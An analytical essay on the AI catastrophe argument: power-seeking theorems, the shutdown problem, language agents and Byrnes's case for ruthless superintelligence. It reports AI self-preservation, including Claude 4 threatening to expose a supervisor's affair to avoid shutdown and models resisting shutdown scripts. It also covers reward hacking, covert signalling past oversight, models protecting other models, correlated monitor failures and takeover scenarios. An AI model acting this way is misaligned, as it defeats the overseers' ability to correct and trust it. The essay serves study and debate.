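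### Why power can't rank every choice

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

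An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It would prefer the position that lets it rule out an outcome, where it expects a utility of 1, to the one that lets it raise an outcome's chance, where it expects 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It would prefer to raise the chance of its favourite, which gives an expected utility of 1/4, compared with 1/9 from ruling out one of the others. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would prefer.

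This problem matters less when an agent has the chance to gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nobody could have quite that much power in practice, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about a system that could plausibly overpower everyone else, and much less informative about systems in a world with many other agents, like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want and seeking power often has serious drawbacks.

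Gallow reaches narrower conclusions. He also starts with random desires, and finds that instrumental rationality still makes some kinds of choice more likely than others, particularly choices that keep options open. But he doesn't think this amounts to seeking power over people. As Thorstad summarises the argument, disempowering humanity might reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also different from a tendency to make them as secure as possible.

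Gallow concludes that any dangerous form of power-seeking requires more specific assumptions about what the agent wants. Near-absolute power may be an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could presumably keep people around if it wanted their company. Even then, the agent would have to want that power enough to accept whatever was needed to get it.

The forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes a broader objection. It accepts that most utility maximisers would seek resources and survival, but argues that most possible minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense. This is really an objection to premise 2, since it denies that the system has a suitable goal. The argument also relies on counting possible minds, which has the same weakness as counting possible goals.

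### What premise 4 needs besides usefulness

For power to be worth seeking, the system must have a real opportunity to get it, the attempt must not cost too much, and no other final goal may outweigh the gain. Suppose a system expects a utility of v if it leaves power alone, w if it tries to gain power and succeeds, and f if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile when

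p × w + (1 − p) × f > v.

Let w be 0.9 and f be 0.1. A system that already expects 0.6 will try only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. A system that expects only 0.2 will try at anything above 12.5 per cent, because it has much less to lose. Suppose both systems also dislike the harm a successful takeover would do, and this lowers w to 0.6. The first system will no longer try, however likely success is, but the second will still try if its chance is above 20 per cent. A mild concern for people may therefore restrain a system that is already doing well but not one that is doing badly.

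Tarsney doesn't estimate how many random agents would seek power if doing so required a given sacrifice, since that would require a precise assumption about how their utilities are distributed. He points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But he thinks it would be more informative to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off.

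A system can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so a wrong goal leads to conflict only if it competes with what people want. Turner and colleagues likewise say they do not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense will disempower others.

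A system might also have a basic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, a dislike of power is no more likely than a taste for it, so the agent might still be more likely than not to seek power. Thorstad rejects this assumption of ignorance for trained systems, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

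The answer shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity. The Anthropic study of cheating showed that a model can state to a user that its goal is to be helpful just after reasoning about a very different goal. A better test would give a system a safe, simulated chance to gain power that would help with its task, and measure how much harm to people it would accept in exchange.

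## Whether a failing system could be stopped

People hearing the catastrophe argument for the first time often reply that someone could switch the machine off. Premise 5 of the argument is that people cannot correct the failure in time, so a working off switch would defeat that premise. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that a system that sought power but never resisted shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. Such a system would also not deceive anyone to stay on.

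The argument therefore depends on a system that resists shutdown and succeeds. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the *shutdown problem* in 2015. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) defines it as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't pose this problem, because it doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it.

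### Why a useful agent might interfere with its button

Suppose the laboratory assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a technician will press its button. It could hide the button, which would lower the chance to 10 per cent, or raise a false alarm, which would increase it to 90 per cent. Thornley's first theorem makes six assumptions about such an agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
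2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects that it values equally.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

If the assistant prefers the outcome of staying on, it will reliably hide the shutdown button, because this raises its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 per cent. If it prefers the outcome of shutting down, it will reliably raise the alarm. The proof doesn't assume the assistant has a utility function, so it covers more agents than earlier results.

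An agent with no preference either way would escape this theorem, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such an agent would be hard to make useful. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Since it prefers four facts in a short run to three, it must also prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

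The first theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering. In practice, interfering would take time and computing power, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that patience weakens this protection. Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and staying on tomorrow without discovering anything. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tonight if that lets it discover 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could train an impatient agent, but it would be less useful for long tasks.

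### What an agent learns from a request to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent might likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked.

One reason an assistant might accept a request to shut down is that the request is evidence of danger. Suppose the assistant values a night of finished experiments at 10, a fatal accident at −1,000 and an early shutdown at 0. If it puts the chance of an accident at 0.5 per cent, carrying on is worth about 5, so it prefers to stay on. If a request to stop raises its estimate to 5 per cent, carrying on is worth about −40, so it prefers to shut down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a well-known proposal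 on this idea, in which a machine is unsure what people want and learns from what they do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of this kind of setup.

An agent could also care directly about people's wishes. It would then not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so Thornley's third assumption would not hold for it.

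The first reply to Thorstad is that an agent can believe a warning and still not care about it. An assistant that values only finished experiments gives no weight to a fatal accident, so a higher chance of one doesn't change its choice. Premise 3 assumes that the system has a wrong goal of roughly this kind. Even an assistant that cares about accidents may think the technician is mistaken. If technicians often raise false alarms, a request to stop might raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, and carrying on would still be worth about 4.

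An agent that cares about obeying an order to stop, but not about the reason for it, could also try to prevent anyone from giving the order. Similarly, a dog that drops things when told to may learn to eat them where its owner can't see. An agent that wants the information the order conveys has no reason to keep people quiet.

Thorstad accepts that his argument would fail for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or care little about them. But Thornley argues only that it would be hard to create agents that *always* do what people want. Thorstad writes that his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me", and he thinks Thornley's claim falls far short of showing that such agents would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

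Thornley had already considered training an agent to be averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Developers could penalise it whenever it blocked someone's access, and after enough training it would stop. But a capable agent could prevent shutdown in many other ways, such as persuading people not to press the button, threatening them, building a decoy or making copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Developers could penalise each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden methods. The aversion might also be too weak to restrain the agent if it could gain much more by interfering than it ever could in training.

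Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks what would make people confident that an agent won't interfere, and he is right that good behaviour in training is not enough. But the theorems alone don't provide good reason to expect catastrophic interference, which is what Thorstad is asking about.

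### Counting the goals that fit training

Thornley's theorems don't predict which preferences training will produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to predict this for a simplified agent. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for the function it learned. They also assume that every reward function that meets this condition is equally likely.

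The agent then enters a new situation, where one action shuts it down and none of the states it can reach appeared in training. Suppose the laboratory assistant moves to a new building with three rooms and can stay in any of them indefinitely. Its learned reward function happens to give 5 for shutting down and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the rooms. The assistant gets the shutdown reward once, but gets a room's reward at every step it stays there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. The best room is therefore worth 3, which is less than 5, so the assistant shuts down.

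Now swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for any one of the rooms. The new function fits the training equally well, because the assistant never encountered any of these states in training. The chosen room is now worth 50 and shutting down is worth at most 0.3, so the assistant stays on. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and at least three-quarters of the functions that fit the training favour staying on. With n rooms, the share is at least

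n/(n + 1).

The rooms can be any states the agent can be sure of returning to, as long as γ is high enough that repeated visits count for more than a single visit.

This improves on Turner and colleagues' theorem in one respect, by excluding goals that conflict with what the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar list their other simplifying assumptions, which are that the agent learns a goal, that the number of states is finite, and that no state has a negative reward. If every room had a negative reward, perhaps because staying on used up energy, the assistant might prefer to shut down.

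Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely. As in his example of the old lady, adding harmful options doesn't make an agent more likely to choose one. He argues that trained networks learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal someone's garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either, even if it had never encountered one in training. In the same way, a model in a new building could apply what it had already learned about requests to stop.

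His objection to the fraction n/(n + 1) is convincing, and no one should treat that fraction as an estimate for a real system. But networks can generalise and still learn the wrong lesson. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right and kept doing so in new levels. A system that always stopped when asked during training might have learned to respect such requests, or only to stop when little is at stake. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that present training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

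### Telling language models to stop

Several groups have tested how language models respond to shutdown. In one test, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad looks more closely at a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

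The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed this up with three leading models. According to Thorstad, they removed the resistance entirely by also telling the models how to shut down, which was to keep asking for the next task. The models still complied when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had a strong desire to survive, being told this should have made them resist more.

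Thorstad concludes that the experiments are weak evidence about catastrophe. They involved one low-stakes task, clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance, and most of the resistance that remained came from one model. The models seem to have been mostly trying to finish their work. However, wanting to finish a task is the kind of motive that, according to instrumental convergence, leads to resistance. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In these experiments, the goal came from the user's instructions, so the user could override it with other instructions. A goal acquired in training might be harder to override.

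Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models on more realistic work in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted a stop request at various points, and had seven models respond. The recordings came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' conversations. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the model had nearly used up its budget. Because a model might reasonably suspect that an intruder had written the request, the researchers also let it check a digital signature.

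Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in the developers' conversations. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any setting.

Models failed to comply much more often in earlier trials without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time and Fable 5 failed 23 per cent. But a model that stops for anyone is also a problem. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never stopped.

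In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, responded to the budget warning by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Of the failures in the developers' conversations, 18.5 per cent were less clear, because the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

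These results suggest that the leading models usually stop when a trusted person clearly tells them to. They provide much less evidence about premise 5, because Biyani and colleagues tested only what models do after they receive a request to stop. A model that manipulated its operator into never making the request would have received a perfect score. The tests also covered only goals given in the models' instructions, and the researchers note that a model that acquired a misaligned goal in training might resist more.

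### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems also suggest a way to design an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. The second and third theorems assume complete preferences, and he proposes training agents to violate this assumption by having preferences only between *trajectories*, or full sequences of events, lasting the same length of time. In the earlier example, such an agent would prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length, but would have a preferential gap between every short run and every long one. Adding a fact to the long run wouldn't create a preference, just as an extra dollar needn't settle the choice between the egg and the wedding album.

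An agent that compares only runs of the same length seems to have no reason to give up anything for a longer run. Suppose it collects coins and must spend one to resist shutdown. For any given run length, it ends up with one coin fewer if it resists than if it doesn't. The lost coin therefore counts against resisting, and the extra time doesn't count in favour.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in *gridworlds*, which are small boards of squares on which an agent moves around and collects coins. By pressing a button, the agent can make the game last longer. As Thorstad describes the work, the researchers scored each agent on two measures. If Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l, then

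neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over all lengths l.

This is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. The other measure is

usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (coins expected in games of length l)/(most coins possible in that length).

After training with a reward designed for this purpose, the agents came close to the highest possible score on both measures.

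Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still do much less good than an ordinary one. Suppose a short game has one coin and a long game has two. An ordinary agent always makes the game longer and collects two coins. A neutral agent does so half the time and collects 1.5 on average, but its usefulness score is still a perfect 1, because it always collects everything available in the time it has. If the long game had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. With ten possible game lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, a neutral agent would collect about a tenth of them on average.

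Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay tax because they would be better off with the money whether or not they went to jail. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

An agent that ignores the benefits of a longer run will not resist shutdown, but for the same reason it will not take harmless steps to keep working, so the design that makes it safer also lowers its performance. If a flat battery ended the laboratory assistant's trajectory, the assistant might see no reason to recharge. People could take over a few chores like that, so the lost performance depends on how much of the agent's useful work involves keeping itself running. The gridworld results are only weak evidence about more capable systems, because a gridworld agent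 has one button to press, while a capable system could stay on in many ways, including persuading people to leave it running.

### From resisting shutdown to existential catastrophe

A system might avoid shutdown by deceiving one operator or copying itself to another server, neither of which would disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown would lead to disempowerment if the system believed it had to disempower everyone to be safe. It might believe this if it had a very long horizon and gave no weight to the harm, as in Cohen's example of an agent that uses ever more energy to guard against a comet.

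For a failure to be catastrophic, the system must also be able to overcome human efforts to stop it. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence that far surpasses people in science, business and war. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of practice without studying any human games. MIRI also argues that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, that connecting more chips is sometimes enough to increase computing power tenfold, and that AI could speed up its own improvement by redesigning itself.

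These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stop improving at the human level, but weaker evidence that a system could quickly overpower people. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because Go has exact rules and a computer can play a game in moments. A system designing a weapon or building a factory would have to wait for materials to arrive and experiments to finish. Faster thinking would help it plan better experiments, but would not speed up physical processes such as the growth of bacteria. A large advantage in software or persuasion might still be enough to overpower people if they had already connected the system to the equipment it needed.

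An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that people who predict catastrophe rarely examine the practical steps it would require. Its authors say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers studying predictions of environmental catastrophe. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough of an extremely potent greenhouse gas to do so. The essay asks why a system that could take over industry on that scale without anyone noticing couldn't also make more warheads.

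This criticism shows how much a scenario can depend on an unexplained physical capability. But RAND studied extinction, and a system might take permanent control without killing everyone.

Running many copies of an AI could make up for some of its physical limits. Switching off one copy leaves the others running, and copies with the same goal may have less reason to compete than people do. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a shared plan to gain power, but either tendency could be a problem for a company that relies on one model to report another. If three monitors each miss 10 per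 cent of sabotage attempts and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same attempt one time in a thousand. If they are copies that make identical mistakes, all three will miss the same attempt one time in ten.

The argument also assumes that people will have little warning. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest there will be some. The Breakthrough essay argues that such incidents are not evidence of looming catastrophe, because they involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards. But the essay acknowledges that the agents hacked into outside databases, so the effects were not confined to the test. People learn most easily from systems that are careless or too weak to succeed, but if a more capable system waited until it could win, its earlier good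 behaviour would provide no warning.

How much a warning helps depends on how people respond. Suppose developers build five systems in succession, each of which tries to take over and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. If people change nothing after each failure, the chance that one of the five succeeds is about 41 per cent. If they fix the problem or stop building such systems after the first failed attempt, the chance is only 10 per cent. People could have several chances to respond before a takeover succeeds, though none afterwards. MIRI believes people can still avert catastrophe with "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". The Breakthrough authors expect the necessary measures to be much less sweeping.

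## Systems that learn by imitating people

Developers of today's most capable systems first trained them to predict human text. Most of the people who wrote that text would not let a laboratory fill with gas to keep an experiment running, so a system that learned its skills from them may also have learned some of their restraint. Such a system could make long plans, as premise 1 of the catastrophe argument requires, and still have goals close enough to people's for premise 3 to be false.

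### Goals written in ordinary language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) defends a version of this objection. A *language agent* is a program that stores sentences recording the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans. It repeatedly passes the relevant sentences to a language model to generate the next step. In one experiment, language agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

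Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid two familiar failures of reinforcement learning (RL) agents. Researchers tried to teach an RL agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. The owner of a language agent can tell it to stack the bricks, and its language model doesn't treat flipping one over as stacking. Another RL agent trained where chests were common and keys were scarce, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake. A language agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed. Language agents also write their plans in sentences, so a person or a weaker AI system could read them and stop a dangerous plan.

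To illustrate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's last four premises, which give about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If language agents cut two of his probabilities to a tenth and halve another, the result is

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95,

or about 0.05 per cent. Smaller reductions, of a half, a quarter and a half, give about 1.9 per cent. Both figures include a guess that developers will in fact choose language agents over other designs.

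The leading systems of 2026 still receive goals in ordinary words and write out plans. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the language model inside the agent would have no information about how the agent used its answers, and therefore no reason to give misleading ones. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the model itself on long tasks, so it can learn a great deal about the effects of its answers. This training also brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards. The model in Anthropic's study of cheating received its tasks in writing, and it still learned to end the test program early.

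Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw part of this. They expected language agents to struggle with tasks requiring trial and error, and warned that companies might then invest more in RL. They were less worried that a written plan might misrepresent how the model reached its decision. A 2023 study had found that a hint in the question could change two earlier models' answers without the models mentioning it, but GPT-4 did not make this mistake when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried it. The loan experiment with MONA gives more reason for concern, since a model trained by ordinary RL learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of a harmless-looking summary.

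Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument has held up better for goals that come only from the user's instructions. In the shutdown experiments, for example, clearer instructions removed most of the models' resistance. The argument is weaker for goals that a model might acquire in training, and for situations unlike anything in human writing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a mining submarine, out of contact with its owners, that discovers intelligent life and finds that the mining harms it. They accept that a language agent might keep mining, but think a person might too.

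### Byrnes's two explanations

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is written as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He agrees with the optimist that today's language models are not like this.

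Byrnes argues that an AI could not run a successful company for years, or invent a new field of science, by choosing actions at random. He thinks only two explanations for such results work in practice. The system may make consequentialist choices, meaning that it searches for actions that bring about outcomes it prefers. RL and model-based planning both produce such choices. Or the system may imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do in its situation and then doing it.

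Byrnes argues that consequentialist choice is ruthless by default because it favours whatever works. A system whose goal is someone's happiness may forcibly drug them because that has the best chance of success. He does not object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips. People also make consequentialist choices, but evolution gave them social instincts that make most of them care about others.

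When a model in pretraining sees that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that nothing in the human brain works so directly, since hearing a word doesn't tell the muscles of the throat how to say it. People imitate one another because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A pretrained model copies without needing such a motive, and it copies kindness along with skill. Kindness in human writing is seldom part of a plan to betray someone, so Byrnes thinks it is reasonable to trust a pretrained model's kindness in much the same way.

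But Byrnes doesn't think imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know. If language models continue to get their ability mostly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and some other kind of AI will get there through consequentialist choice. If someone finds a way to make language models go far beyond human data, he thinks it would require giving them the full power of consequentialist choice. In both cases, he concludes, superintelligence would be ruthless unless someone first invented a way to prevent it. He expects the first case, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that.

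Readers asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two explanations. He replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He thinks that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a reason to doubt that a third approach exists, but it doesn't rule one out. One reader pointed out that people also learn from countless small surprises, which doesn't look like imitation or a dangerous form of consequentialist choice.

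### The sealed box

Byrnes explains the limit of imitation with a thought experiment. Suppose someone seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. Humanity also had no outside help, and since 30,000 BC it has invented writing, science and the modern economy. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not make comparable progress.

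The models would need to store their discoveries. They could write notes and reread them before each task, but Byrnes thinks language models cope badly with a large body of new, connected ideas that appears only in their input. A reader asked whether people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking careful notes. Byrnes replied that such people could not invent linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, because each would need much longer than an hour to understand the notes and so would never add to them.

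The models could instead learn by changing their own parameters, but they would then need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, they would train on their own mistakes, which would accumulate. If they kept whatever led to good results, they would be relying on consequentialist choice, which Byrnes expects to gradually replace what they had learned from people. If each year of work replaced 1 per cent of the influences on the models' behaviour, less than 1 per cent of the original influence would remain after 460 years.

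One reader suggested training the models' character throughout this process. If a tenth of the new influences each year came from character training, its share would settle at 10 per cent instead of falling to zero. The reader also thought models might interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, as people do, and so strengthen those values. Byrnes doubted that kindness could survive unlimited learning of this kind. He complained that people who work on language models tend to assume someone will solve continual learning, without asking where the new training data would come from.

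Another reader used the human example against Byrnes. People make discoveries through consequentialist choice tempered by social instincts, so a model could perhaps learn the whole process, including the instincts, by imitation. If people would succeed in the box where language models would fail, the models are imperfect imitations of people, and a better imitation might succeed without becoming ruthless.

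Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating what someone knows, but not how that person learns. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory. If it read the diaries of a thousand students, it would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody had invented yet. Byrnes accepts that kindness can probably be combined with powerful consequentialist choice, because people have both, and he is trying to find out how to do this in an AI.

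Nobody has tried anything like the sealed box, so these are competing predictions. Byrnes argues that selecting ideas by their results leads to ruthlessness, but this also depends on which results count. If the models kept a theorem only when a reliable program had checked its proof, this would not obviously reward them for manipulating people. Keeping whatever made the most money would be much more worrying. The box is also a very demanding test, and a system that failed it might still do great harm. On the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he didn't know how much ability a system would need to take over the world.

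### What reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes's account of present systems relies on the claim that their ability comes almost entirely from pretraining. *Foom & Doom 2* puts the share at 99 per cent. In its "somewhat-made-up" example, a model with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 per cent, and later training to 30 per cent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and later training about 8, which makes pretraining's share about 95 per cent, slightly less than Byrnes claims.

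In practice, those last 8 bits turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. A small contribution to ability could also greatly affect a model's aims. Byrnes himself suspects that rewarding models for success on checkable tasks has made them more likely to lie and cheat.

He cites three papers from 2025 in support of his claim about ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared *base models*, which in their mathematics experiments had only been pretrained, with versions that had also gone through RL. They measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

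1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model with a 1 per cent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt would solve about 1 per cent of the problems in one attempt and about 92 per cent within 256 attempts. If RL produced a model that always solved 60 per cent of the problems and never solved the rest, it would do much better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 256.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The models trained by RL did better when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also checked for lucky guesses on the hardest problems in another set. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt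 contained sound reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is another form of imitation, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar improvements without any further training. If a base model gives an answer x the probability p(x), their method aims to choose it with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1.

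With α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method therefore favours answers to which the base model already gave high probability. On single attempts, it matched and sometimes beat a leading RL method.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues summarise the third paper, by Venhoff and colleagues, as finding that models trained to reason mainly learn when to use methods the base model already has. Their own experiments, published in October 2026, complicate that finding. RL raised a small Qwen model's success rate on single attempts from 10 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model had 4 billion parameters. Karan and Du's method helped a little on an easier set of problems, but on AIME it did no better than always choosing the most likely next word.

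The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next word or part of a word differed. These substitutions were made about 4 per cent of the time and recovered about 90 per cent of the improvement from RL. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually did, recovered 35 per cent by itself. The success rate was 18.4 per cent with the RL-trained model's choices at the points of disagreement, but only 14.7 per cent with the base model's.

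These results support Byrnes in one respect, because the base model wrote 96 per cent of the successful text. But they also show that RL can teach a model to make a few decisions that change all the text that follows, and that sampling more cleverly from the base model doesn't always recover those decisions. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model alone.

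RL may also add more to a model's abilities if developers use it differently. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model cannot learn from a problem through ordinary RL if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reward. According to its title, a curriculum (a planned sequence of training tasks) can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

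The experiments by Yue and by Zhang used openly available models, most of them much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Byrnes admits in the Doom Debates interview that researchers outside the major companies may not know the best methods. He has also described evidence that would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a capable model entirely by RL and found that it wasn't ruthless. He might also be confused if researchers found that RL-trained models gave answers their base models had almost no chance of producing, even with clever sampling.

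### New mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a useful test of how far a system can go beyond human data, because people can check the results. Byrnes attributes language models' success on Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of similar problems that people have published, most of which use a limited set of techniques. This explanation would be less convincing if an AI system proved a theorem that no mathematician had proved. If the system wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matched the theorem.

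A correct proof of an important new theorem would be strong evidence that AI systems can go at least a step beyond human knowledge. Byrnes accepts in the interview that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept when existing knowledge was close to it. He doubts that a model could then spend months developing the concept and build new fields on top of it. A single proof would not show whether a model could do this, or how much of the model's ability came from RL.

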